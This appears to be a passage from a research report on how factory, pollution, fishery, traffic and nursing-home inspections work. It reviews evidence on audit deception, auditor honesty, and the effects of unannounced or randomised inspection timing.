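Recorded violations usually fall as a factory goes through more audits. In Short and colleagues' data, auditors recorded 0.9 fewer violations in the second audit than in the first, 2.2 fewer in the third and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. In Hugill and colleagues' sample, the average fell from 7.2 to 5.6 from one audit to the next, though part of that drop may be due to follow-up audits that checked only the problems already on record.

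Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021) quotes Kuruvilla's team as finding almost no change in the average number of violations per audit between 2011 and 2018. The two findings come from different data, but both could be true of the same programme if new factories kept joining it with high violation counts. A single factory's progress can also be erratic. Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* cites a factory in a study of the shoe company New Balance that was assessed 13 times in three years, with scores ranging from 5 to 87 out of 100.

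All these records omit violations that nobody detected. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the detection probability. If auditors detect 80% of violations at both visits, a fall from 7.2 to 5.6 recorded violations means that the true number fell from 9 to 7. But the record would be the same if all 9 violations remained and better hiding reduced the detection probability to 62%.

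A buyer can get some idea of whether conditions have improved or violations are better hidden by looking at each kind of violation separately, since a missing emergency exit is harder to hide than illegal overtime. Earlier research that Hugill and colleagues review found faster improvement in health and safety than in freedom of association, the right to form and join unions. This is consistent with real improvement where hiding is hard, but exits are also easier to provide than a free union. Both their study and Short and colleagues' exclude freedom of association because auditors in different countries interpreted it differently, so neither can test this explanation.

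Auditors rarely record some abuses. In Kuruvilla's reliable audits, they recorded fewer than 0.1 forced labour violations per audit. The auditing firm ELEVATE compared its audits with its own surveys, which workers answer on their phones. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) reports that 28% of the Indian workers surveyed had experienced sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of ELEVATE's audits in India found inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment. In Bangladesh, 30% of the workers surveyed had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, and 0.18% of audits found inhumane treatment.

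The surveys count workers while the Indian audit figure counts audits, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The workers who answered may also have been unusual, or have worked at other factories. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by small interview samples. If an auditor interviewed 42 workers and they answered as the Indian workers did on their phones, about 12 would report harassment. It is more likely that workers will not discuss harassment with a stranger at the factory. ELEVATE itself says that audits are not designed to capture harassment or forced labour.

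Better audit scores may not mean better treatment of workers either. Kuruvilla and three colleagues studied Chinese factories that supplied two global companies. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* summarises their finding that factories with higher scores in the buyer's audits did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions.

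### What workers describe

Transparentem collected the most detailed testimony about audit deception. It found evidence of deception at most of the nearly 20 factories and spinning mills it investigated in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Its investigators met workers away from the workplace, without their employers' knowledge, and interviewed most of them alone and in their own language. Ordinary audits usually don't provide these conditions. According to Human Rights Watch, only 10% of 250 large fashion brands surveyed in 2020 said their audits included interviews away from the factory.

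The method is better for learning how deception works than for measuring how common it is. Transparentem did not choose its sites at random or ask every worker about audits. The subject often came up while workers were discussing something else, and some had not seen what their co-workers described. Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia explicitly denied the findings. The silence of the others isn't an admission, because Transparentem did not ask about deception in every request for comment.

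Transparentem cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors in which 40% had met workers who seemed coached, and a 2016 survey at 18 factories in Myanmar in which 20% of workers said they had been told to hide children during inspections. In 2010 the Fair Labor Association said that 40% of the suppliers it audited that year had shown it fake wage records. Bennett, Jarratt and Cribb drew on more than 50 interviews with workers in several countries. A man in Honduras said that managers announced audits over a loudspeaker one or two weeks ahead and handed out scripts. He added that workers rarely needed the scripts because the auditors asked about production, not wages or hours. A worker in Ethiopia said that managers put out soap for the auditors and collected it afterwards, and workers in Myanmar gave similar accounts.

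A supplier may not know about a violation. In Malaysia, Transparentem found that recruitment agents had coached foreign workers to lie about the fees they had paid for their jobs, and had given them inaccurate receipts. A factory manager who relied on those receipts could give an auditor false information in good faith. Threatening the factory with a tougher audit would then achieve little unless it led the manager to investigate the agents.

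Experienced auditors try to get around coaching by asking questions indirectly. One told Human Rights Watch that when workers say they work eight hours with no overtime, he asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. But an auditor with two days on site can't ask every question three different ways. Another auditing expert described an investigation that took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers, but said that buyers pay for such work only after a scandal or the threat of an import ban.

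### Violations that auditors find but do not report

Auditing firms leave some violations out of their reports. Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors, most of them with over a decade's experience. One had audited a factory in Myanmar for a Japanese brand and submitted more than 20 findings. Her supervisor sent the report back with nine, explaining that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor discovered that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, and was told to mention it in an email but not in the report. In both cases the client was the buyer, so having the buyer pay for the audit did not ensure a complete report.

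Suppliers that choose their own auditors can apply pressure before the audit begins. The owner of an auditing firm said that suppliers ask whether its auditors are "strict or flexible" and hint at 50 or 100 further audits. An auditor in Indonesia estimated that clients had punished his firm for accurate reporting in about 20% of his cases. These accounts are anonymous and come from people willing to criticise their industry, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they suggest that the 8% difference in Short and colleagues' data understates the influence of money, because it compares supplier-paid audits with buyer-paid audits that may also have been softened.

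A lawsuit over V.K. Garment, a supplier in Thailand, may show how this works through the auditing firm's own documents. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (June 2025) uses the case to argue against relying on private audits. It says that Intertek wrote up one audit in three different ways to suit its client, breached workers' confidentiality, and appeared to try to discredit a worker's testimony. These are a critic's allegations, and the case was still before the British courts when the report was published. If they are correct, a researcher who received only one version of the audit could not have known what the other two contained.

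Outsiders rarely see any version of an audit report. When Human Rights Watch examined the main audit schemes in 2022, SA8000 and WRAP published the names of the factories they had certified, but not the underlying reports. Sedex's SMETA and the amfori BSCI scheme published neither. One auditing expert said his firm would spend more time checking its findings if it had to publish its reports.

### The case for audits and for worker-led monitoring

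The industry's main defence is that buyers have nothing better. *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry* reports that the BSCI has called audits "the most reliable tool available" for seeing what happens in factories. Avedis Seferian, the head of WRAP, told Bennett and colleagues that even the harshest critics would admit that conditions have improved. But he also compared brands that pay for audits of their own suppliers to a fox guarding a henhouse. WRAP made 629 follow-up audits of certified factories in 2019 and found new problems in a third of these audits. This shows that audits can detect violations after certification, but also that a certificate soon goes out of date.

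Nate Herman of the American Apparel and Footwear Association credits audits with helping to reduce child labour, but accepts that the same problems keep returning after factories have agreed to correct them. Andre Raghu, a former auditing executive who now rates auditors, would keep the parts of the system that work, but says that nearly 90% of the auditors his firm has assessed do not understand or acknowledge a duty of care towards workers.

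One critic, Scott Nova, told a US congressional commission in 2024 that tens of thousands of audits had left dangerous factories as deadly as before, which he called "a perfect track record of failure". Disasters at factories that had passed audits show that a pass is weak evidence of safety, even for hazards that are hard to hide. Nova's verdict is too harsh for auditing in general, though, because the fires that audits prevent go unnoticed.

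Many critics want workers to do much of the monitoring themselves. The best-known example is the Fair Food Program on farms in the United States, which Greg Asbed helped to create. Workers can complain at any time to an independent monitor, which investigates and also carries out extensive audits. Large food companies that have signed binding agreements stop buying from farms that fail to comply. In the timing models, a complaint line keeps the chance of inspection above zero at all times, and it draws on workers who already know where any second set of books is kept.

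The audit records offer some indirect support for this approach. Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers improved more in countries with a freer press and more campaign groups. An advantage in these conditions as large as the Philippines has over Vietnam was associated with an average improvement of 33% instead of 22%. That gap is much larger than the one between announced and unannounced audits. The Conversation cites a separate Cornell analysis in which compliance rose significantly when workers could bargain with managers over their conditions.

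Neither result is a direct test of a worker-led programme, and such a programme still has to overcome workers' fear that the factory will lose orders if they complain truthfully. Buyers would also have to help pay for repairs, and few do so voluntarily. When Transparentem contacted 46 brands about recruitment fees at Malaysian factories, 34 agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money to repay the workers.

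## Randomised experiments with auditors and inspectors

The audit records can't show whether auditors are more lenient when the supplier pays them, because buyers chose who paid. In a randomised experiment, researchers avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide who gets a new inspection regime. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the regime. Four such experiments, three in India and one in Chile, changed how auditors earned their fees, how many visits inspectors made and how predictable those visits were. The inspected parties were polluting factories, fish sellers and drivers, who faced penalties from a government. None of the experiments involved a buyer and its suppliers.

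### Auditors who no longer depend on the plants they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor can lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

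Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a reform. For two years, each chosen plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

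Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants outside the reform, without warning those plants' auditors. The results showed how much the usual system had missed.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |
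| Implied detection probability | 35% | 86% |

The last row assumes that auditors never report a violation where there is none. In the basic inspection game with a penalty of 80, the inspection rate needed to deter a supplier would fall from 57% to 23% with such an improvement.

Auditors under the usual system seem to have invented readings just low enough to pass. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The reform reduced the share of auditors' readings in this range to 39%, still above the 14% for re-checks at the reformed plants.

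The experiment is most relevant to the model of bribed auditors, which assumes that an auditor is either honest or corrupt. In Gujarat, an audit firm's honesty depended on the system it worked under. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system. The experiment can't show whether the plants had been bribing auditors or buying cheap reports from firms that skipped the work.

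The experiment also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got all the parts. The best clue is that reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although there were no reformed plants without the bonus for comparison. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they now expected re-checks there too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee would have worked alone, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

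The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at plants in the comparison group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, this is about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit is 30, and the average was 191 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

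Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because mild polluters had little to fear from a truthful report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

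The audit reports showed more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others, so anyone who looked only at the reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A buyer that makes its auditors more honest should expect worse audit results even as conditions in its factories improve.

Even after the reform, plants in both groups knew the audit dates and could have run their filters only on those days. That can't explain lower pollution six months later, but it may have made the audit readings too favourable.

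### More inspections for little gain

A second experiment with the same regulator ran during much of the same period. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected plants and required it to assign the extra visits at random. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, 481 of the 960 plants in the sample got the new regime. Each plant in the programme was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, which makes about three a year.

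This experiment comes close to directly testing the basic inspection game, in which a supplier complies once inspections are frequent enough. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors cited more than twice as many plants for violations, but the number of extreme polluters they found did not rise, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. Random visits went mostly to plants whose violations it would rarely punish. Suppose that cleaning up costs a plant 20 a year and closure would cost it 100. If the regulator acts on mild violations less than 10% of the time, two extra visits a year add less than 20 to a mild polluter's expected penalty, so it keeps polluting.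 For an extreme polluter, a single visit adds more than 70, but the worst plants were already getting plenty of visits.

In the working paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that a randomly assigned visit cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. In the published version, they used simulations and found that visits the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. These figures depend on a model of how plants and the regulator behave. The experiment changed both the number of visits and the choice of targets, so it had no group in which inspectors made extra visits to plants they chose themselves.

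Inspectors who choose their own targets may spare their friends. Kang and Silveira, in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, looked for this kind of favouritism in the enforcement of water pollution rules in California. They attribute most of the differences in punishment for similar violations to how much compliance costs the polluter, and much less to the preferences of individual regulators. They estimate that removing regulators' discretion over punishments would raise the cost of enforcement and reduce compliance among some polluters. Their study is not an experiment, and it concerns penalties rather than inspection visits, but it also suggests that discretion can improve enforcement.

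The value of a regulator's discretion over which plants to inspect depends on how much it knows about them. Gujarat's regulator targeted its visits aggressively even though it knew little about how much each plant polluted. Honest audits could have provided that information, so the two reforms might have worked better together than either did alone.

### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' habits

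In both Gujarat experiments, the inspected party could either pollute less or carry on. An experiment in Chile also recorded how people hid their violations. Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. Sellers move in groups, called circuits, between street markets on fixed days of the week. In September 2015, government inspectors began regularly checking the markets for illegal hake. Anyone caught selling it would lose the fish and pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

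Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomised these visits across 106 circuits, 83 of which received inspections. Some circuits had visits on the same days each week and others on changing days. Separately, some had one visit a week and others two. To measure sales, the researchers sent 29 trained shoppers to try to buy hake, including fish that was not on display. The sellers didn't know about these shoppers, and the inspectors didn't know there was a study.

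The experiment tests a model in which sellers learn to evade inspections. Suppose a seller gains v from a day's illegal sales, expects an inspection with probability θ and would lose Ω if caught. Selling openly earns v − θΩ on average. Hiding the fish costs c but removes a share g of the risk, so it earns v − θΩ(1 − g) − c. In the paper's simulations, Ω is 18, c is 0.1 and v averages 1. With those values, a beginner who doesn't know how to reduce the risk stops selling once θ exceeds 5.6%. An experienced seller who can remove 70% of the risk continues until θ reaches 16.7%.

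Each visit therefore discourages sales by making the seller expect more inspections, but it also teaches the seller how inspectors search, which makes hiding more effective. In the backfiring condition, suppliers hide more because tougher audits make hiding more profitable. Sellers in Chile's markets could also get better at hiding, which is a different mechanism.

Some sellers hid their hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this story, although many sellers admitted to the undercover shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits used one of these two tricks. After four visits, almost all did. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected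 one.

Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points. Total hake sales, including hidden and "frozen" fish, fell by only 13 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. The type of inspection schedule made a large difference.

| Programme | Fall in the chance that a stall sells any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 6 points | $13.11 |
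| Unpredictable inspections | 19 points | $4.51 |
| Inspections twice a week | 7 points | $17.79 |
| Inspections once a week | 16 points | $4.13 |
| Information for consumers | 13 points | $4.98 |

The advantage of unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance. They were also cheaper per fish, even though the agency had to keep inspectors on call. The gap between one and two visits a week is much less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak nevertheless conclude that frequent visits backfired. Their best evidence is that the two groups behaved alike at first and diverged later in the month, as the model predicts. But in their simulations, frequent inspections become the better choice again once everyone has finished learning. The experiment gives reason to expect diminishing returns from more visits, but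 it is weak evidence that more visits do harm.

Predictable inspections failed partly because sellers moved their illegal hake sales to other days and markets. Each market opens on its own days, so inspectors who always came on the same day always came to the same market. Sellers offered more hake on days and in markets where they had not seen an inspector, and took less trouble to hide it there. This comparison is not fully randomised, because the inspectors partly chose which markets to visit, but the pattern is what one would expect if sellers knew the weekly inspection schedule.

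The information campaign used letters, 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales about as much as inspections did, and sellers who faced only the campaign did not hide their fish, because hiding it would not help them sell to customers who didn't want it. Combining the campaign with inspections worked no better than either alone. The result for all hake sales is of borderline statistical significance, and the comparison group, which had neither programme, was only nine circuits. The Chilean government expanded the campaign the following year and ran similar ones for three other species, which was sensible for an agency that did not want to keep redesigning its inspections as sellers found new ways to evade them.

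### Drivers who took another road

Police face a similar choice when they set up checkpoints for drunk drivers. The busiest or most dangerous road should yield the most arrests, but local drivers soon learn to avoid it. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan in which some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location and others rotated it among three. The researchers also varied the campaign's intensity. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that 123 of the 183 police stations in the sample ran checkpoints, while the rest carried on as usual.

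Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* adds that the benefits lasted up to three months after the campaign ended, and that rotation removed the advantage of taking other routes.

The experiment tests a "multi-armed bandit" model, in which a gambler can learn the odds of several slot machines only by playing them. A driver likewise learns which roads have police by using them. Suppose police run a checkpoint two nights a week. If it is always on the main road, a drunk driver has a 29% chance of meeting it there on any given night and no chance on the two back roads. If police instead choose one of the three roads at random each time, the chance falls to about 10% on the main road and rises from zero to about 10% on each back road.

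In an earlier draft, Banerjee and colleagues made a good argument for fixed checkpoints. Drivers may take some time to notice a short campaign, and until they do, police can concentrate on the most productive spot. The results suggest that drivers in Rajasthan learned too quickly for this to work. A buyer may have even less time before suppliers adapt, because managers at neighbouring factories can warn each other.

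The plan also depended on the police carrying it out, which had been a problem in earlier work with the same force. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* that three reforms that would have limited middle managers' freedom had no effect because the police implemented them poorly. In a second experiment, officers who ran checkpoints well could earn a transfer from the reserve barracks to a more desirable station, and their performance improved greatly. Audit staff may also need a reward for making the inconvenient visits that a random schedule requires.

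### Choosing targets by risk and dates by chance

Random visits did badly in Gujarat, while unpredictable visits did well in Chile and Rajasthan. These results are compatible because the experiments randomised different things. Gujarat's extra inspections didn't use what the regulator knew about which plants were dirty. In Chile and Rajasthan, inspectors kept looking for the same violation among the same people, and chance decided only where or when they looked.

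A buyer can therefore use what it knows about each supplier to decide how often to audit it, and pick the dates at random. For example, it could give a high-risk factory a 15% chance of an audit each month and a low-risk factory a 3% chance. Even the low-risk factory could never be sure of a month without an audit. Letting the lower chance fall to zero would be a mistake, because a supplier that had earned a good reputation by hiding its violations would then never be audited.

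The results from Chile and Rajasthan also fit the timing models, because the evidence disappeared quickly. In Chile a seller could get rid of a fish in a day, and in Rajasthan a drunk driver was sober by the next afternoon. Neither experiment tested violations that leave lasting evidence, such as a missing fire escape.

In both places, people avoided inspectors by moving. A factory can do the same by sending work to a subcontractor, as Quaker did with Walmart's dog costumes. To copy the rotating checkpoints, a buyer would have to include possible subcontractors in the draw, so it would need to know where they are. It could start looking for them at factories whose orders exceed what their machines and workers could produce.

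One of the two Gujarat experiments roughly doubled the number of inspections. The other left the number of audits unchanged but more than doubled the chance that an audit would report a violation. In the basic game, a violator should respond the same way to either change, because only the product of the two matters. Yet only the more honest audits reduced pollution significantly. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differed, but a plausible explanation is that the dirtiest plants already had many inspections, so a few more gave them little reason to change, whereas their audit reports had been protecting them.

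Re-checking some audits also costs a buyer less than commissioning many more. If a re-check costs as much as the original audit, repeating one in five adds 20% to the cost of auditing, while doubling the number of audits adds 100%. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call the estimate tentative, and it leaves out part of what the plants spent on cutting pollution.

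### What carries over to export factories

An export factory may have far more to lose than a fish seller, so, as in Malik's model, it has reason to spend more on hiding. If hiding halves a 20% risk of getting caught, it is worth $20 to a seller who faces a $200 fine and $100,000 to a factory that would lose $1 million in profit. For $100,000, the factory could pay a consultant and keep a second set of books. The tricks in Chile's markets were crude because better ones weren't worth the money. Factories probably hide more, and more skilfully, than these experiments suggest.

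Higher stakes also give a factory more reason to fix the problem. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat are the closest parallel to a supplier that could lose its main customer, because the regulator could close them. About 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the study. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution when auditors began to report accurately. The same may not happen with payroll audits, because an honest engineer with the right equipment can measure pollution directly, while an honest auditor may still believe a false payroll.

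A re-check by a second auditor catches a first auditor who invents results, because the second gets a different answer. But if the factory shows both auditors the same false time sheets and the same coached workers, their reports will agree and both will be wrong. A useful re-check of working hours would need a different source, such as bank transfers or interviews away from the factory. Even then, the supplier may shift its deception elsewhere. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study of Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information on firms' revenues. Firms then reported more revenue but also higher costs, so they paid about the same tax.

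None of the experiments tested whether inspectors would keep their promises without outside pressure. The researchers drew up the schedules and, in Gujarat, assigned the auditors and raised the money to pay them. The results therefore support the models in which an inspector can commit to a policy. A buyer's audit department has no research team watching it, and may eventually go back to convenient dates and familiar auditors.

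The experiments were also short. The fish ban lasted a month and the audit reform two years, while suppliers that deal with the same buyer for a decade have much longer to learn how to evade inspection. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the re-checks might eventually begin to collude with the auditors. Something similar happened to a scheme to monitor nurses in India, which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also cite. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

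Chile's cheap alternative, informing consumers, will be hard to copy for factories. Once Chilean shoppers knew about the ban, they could tell that any hake on sale in September was illegal, but a shopper can't tell from a shirt whether the factory locked its fire doors, and usually doesn't know which factory made it. Campaigners could ask shoppers to avoid a brand, but the brand would then have a reason to keep its audit reports private, and its suppliers would have even more to lose from an honest report.

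## What happens between inspections

Inspectors normally see what happens at a site only during the inspection, so audit records reveal little about the rest of the year. The Gujarat experiment addressed this by sending engineers to re-check plants, and the Chile experiment by sending undercover shoppers to buy fish. A few researchers have instead found records that cover every day. Satellites measure the air around American pollution monitors on days when the monitors are off, and nursing homes' payrolls show how many staff worked in months when an inspection was unlikely.

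### Pollution on days when the monitors are off

The EPA uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to judge whether US counties meet national limits on airborne particles. In 1993 it estimated that running a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every sixth day. It lets many sites sample every sixth day, and it publishes the sampling dates for the whole year in advance.

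In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared satellite measurements of the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap around sites that took measurements every day, or around some 800 monitors that mostly used the same calendar but were not used to enforce limits. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap then disappeared. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to other days.

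The gap was widest when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine particles had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when pollution was well below the limit. If a 7% gap lasted all year and pollution on the ground followed the satellite measurements, a county whose monitor recorded an average of 14.5 would have a true average of about 15.3 and would pass when it should have failed.

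The EPA penalises whole counties, so a factory gains little by cutting back alone. Local governments have more at stake because they can lose federal road funding. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less and save energy, and found that cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. That increase amounts to only about 100 warnings in ten years, so it can explain only a small part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which ran at about 60% of capacity and could easily postpone a day's production. Postponing production would be much harder for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

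Around sites that took measurements every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. More frequent monitoring therefore seems to reduce evasion here, perhaps because cutting back twice as often costs twice as much. Random dates could also help, but technicians have to collect the filters by hand, and Zou doubts that local governments would keep the dates secret from polluters. Zou prefers monitors that run continuously, though even those need protection from the people who operate them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

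### How nursing homes respond to the inspection cycle

American nursing homes don't know the date of their next inspection, but they can make a good guess. Federal law requires state inspectors to visit each home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the last one, so a home inspected in January can expect not to be inspected again that summer.

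Gandhi and colleagues studied how homes respond, using daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they combine total staffing, nurses' hours, weekend staffing and six other measures into an index of effort, which corresponds to care in the models of hiding. They compare each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle and adjust for changes that affected all homes in the same week. They use Medicare records from 2013 to 2019 to study patients' survival.

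| Weeks since the last inspection | Inspection hazard | Effort and patient survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Near zero, but inspectors may return to check corrections | High at first, then falling |
| 21 to 35 | Near zero | Lowest |
| After 35 | Rises steeply, to roughly 10% a week | Rise until the next inspection |

A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower patient mortality. Effort usually varies by only about a tenth of a standard deviation over an inspection cycle, so the effect on deaths in a single home is too small to detect. The effect adds up across homes because state agencies make about 15,500 of these inspections a year.

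Changes in the mix of patients don't seem to explain the pattern. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's chance of survival from information recorded before admission, and the average prediction stayed flat throughout the cycle. The pattern also persisted when they followed patients for a year, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. Most of the benefit went to patients in their first 90 days at a home, who are at the greatest risk.

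Homes do not seem to be reliably tipped off about inspections. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing jumped when the inspectors arrived, not before. Public records show the jump several days before the listed inspection date because that date is the day the inspection ended. Homes also did slightly worse when inspectors came early, with about 0.1 more violations for every ten weeks earlier, whereas a home with a reliable tip-off would have been ready whenever they came.

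Some direct evidence also suggests that irregular timing helps. In states where the intervals between inspections varied more, homes' effort fell more slowly after an inspection and rose just as fast before the next one. But states differ in many other ways, and none inspects homes at completely random times.

### Why an even risk produces more effort

In the nursing home data, effort rises with the weekly chance of inspection, but each further increase in that chance adds less effort (a concave relationship). One likely reason is that a home can add a few shifts cheaply, but a large, sudden increase requires overtime and agency staff, which cost more. Suppose a home adds 6 hours of nursing a day when the weekly chance is 2%, and 8 hours when it is 4%. If the chance is 2% all year, the home adds 6 hours a day. If the chance is zero for half the year and 4% for the other half, it adds an average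 of only 4 hours a day, for about the same number of inspections.

To estimate what a constant hazard would achieve, Gandhi and colleagues modeled a home that chooses its effort every week by weighing the cost of effort against the violations it would avoid if an inspector came soon. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and sudden changes in effort cost extra. Effort in the week of the visit has a weight of 75% in determining the inspector's findings, and effort in the week before has a weight of 19%, so effort months earlier has almost no effect. Gandhi and colleagues fitted the model to the observed staffing and violations, then changed the hazard and calculated how homes would respond. They used the observed link between effort and survival to estimate how the changes in effort would affect the number of deaths.

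The model also measures how much the regulator knows about each home's quality. Quality has a permanent part, which the regulator learns in the long run, and a part that changes from week to week. An inspection reduces the regulator's uncertainty to about 6% of its maximum, but without another inspection it rises again towards 53%. The table shows information as the share of uncertainty removed.

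| Simulated schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information |
|---|---|---|
| Current number, current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Current number, unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current number, fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more, unpredictable | 1,225 | 56.8% |
| 25% fewer, unpredictable | 735 | 52.8% |

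Unpredictable timing saves 10% more lives than the current timing with the same number of inspections, but gives the regulator 2.7% less information. Fixed dates save 12.9% fewer lives and add almost no information. Varas and colleagues had shown in theory that random timing encourages more effort and fixed timing provides more information, but not how large each effect would be. The information effect is small here because quality changes quickly. After 26 weeks, only about a quarter of any temporary change in a home's quality remains, so a year-old result is hardly more useful than a two-year-old one.

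Gandhi and colleagues also say that extra inspections are 50% more effective at saving lives when their timing is unpredictable. That figure seems to include the benefit of unpredictability itself. In their results, 25% more inspections save another 226 lives with the current timing and another 247 with unpredictable timing, a difference of only 9%.

### How far to trust the simulated lives

Gandhi and colleagues observed the cycles in inspections, staffing and survival. All the figures for lives saved, including the 886 for the current system, come from the simulation, because nobody has observed what these homes would do without inspections. The paper gives a 95% range of about 840 to 930 for the 886. That range appears to leave out uncertainty in the link between effort and survival. Including it would widen the range to roughly 620 to 1,150. The 886 could also be too low, because it excludes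 the violations that homes correct after an inspection.

The percentage differences between schedules are more reliable, because an error in the link between effort and survival would change all the totals in proportion, but they still depend on the model. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that unpredictable timing would save 12.2% more lives and fixed dates 16.5% fewer. Both effects kept the same direction when they revised the model, but a regulator shouldn't plan around the exact percentages.

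Completely unpredictable timing would also conflict with the law. If every home had a constant 1 in 53 chance of an inspection each week, about 29% of the gaps between inspections would be longer than the legal maximum of 15 months. A regulator could inspect any home not yet visited just before the deadline, but staff at homes close to the deadline would then know that an inspection was coming. The regulator would probably still get much of the benefit by moving some inspections into the months when staff now feel safe from them, since the first small increase in risk has the largest effect on effort.

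### Drug factories and hospitals

Nursing home inspections all come without notice, so they can't show what notice does. Drug factories offer a better comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has almost always inspected domestic factories without notice but has generally told foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Several investigators told GAO that advance notice made it harder to see a factory's normal working conditions. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that foreign sites had more than twice as many serious deficiencies as domestic ones, even with advance notice. This comparison can't isolate the effect of notice, because the factories differ in many other ways.

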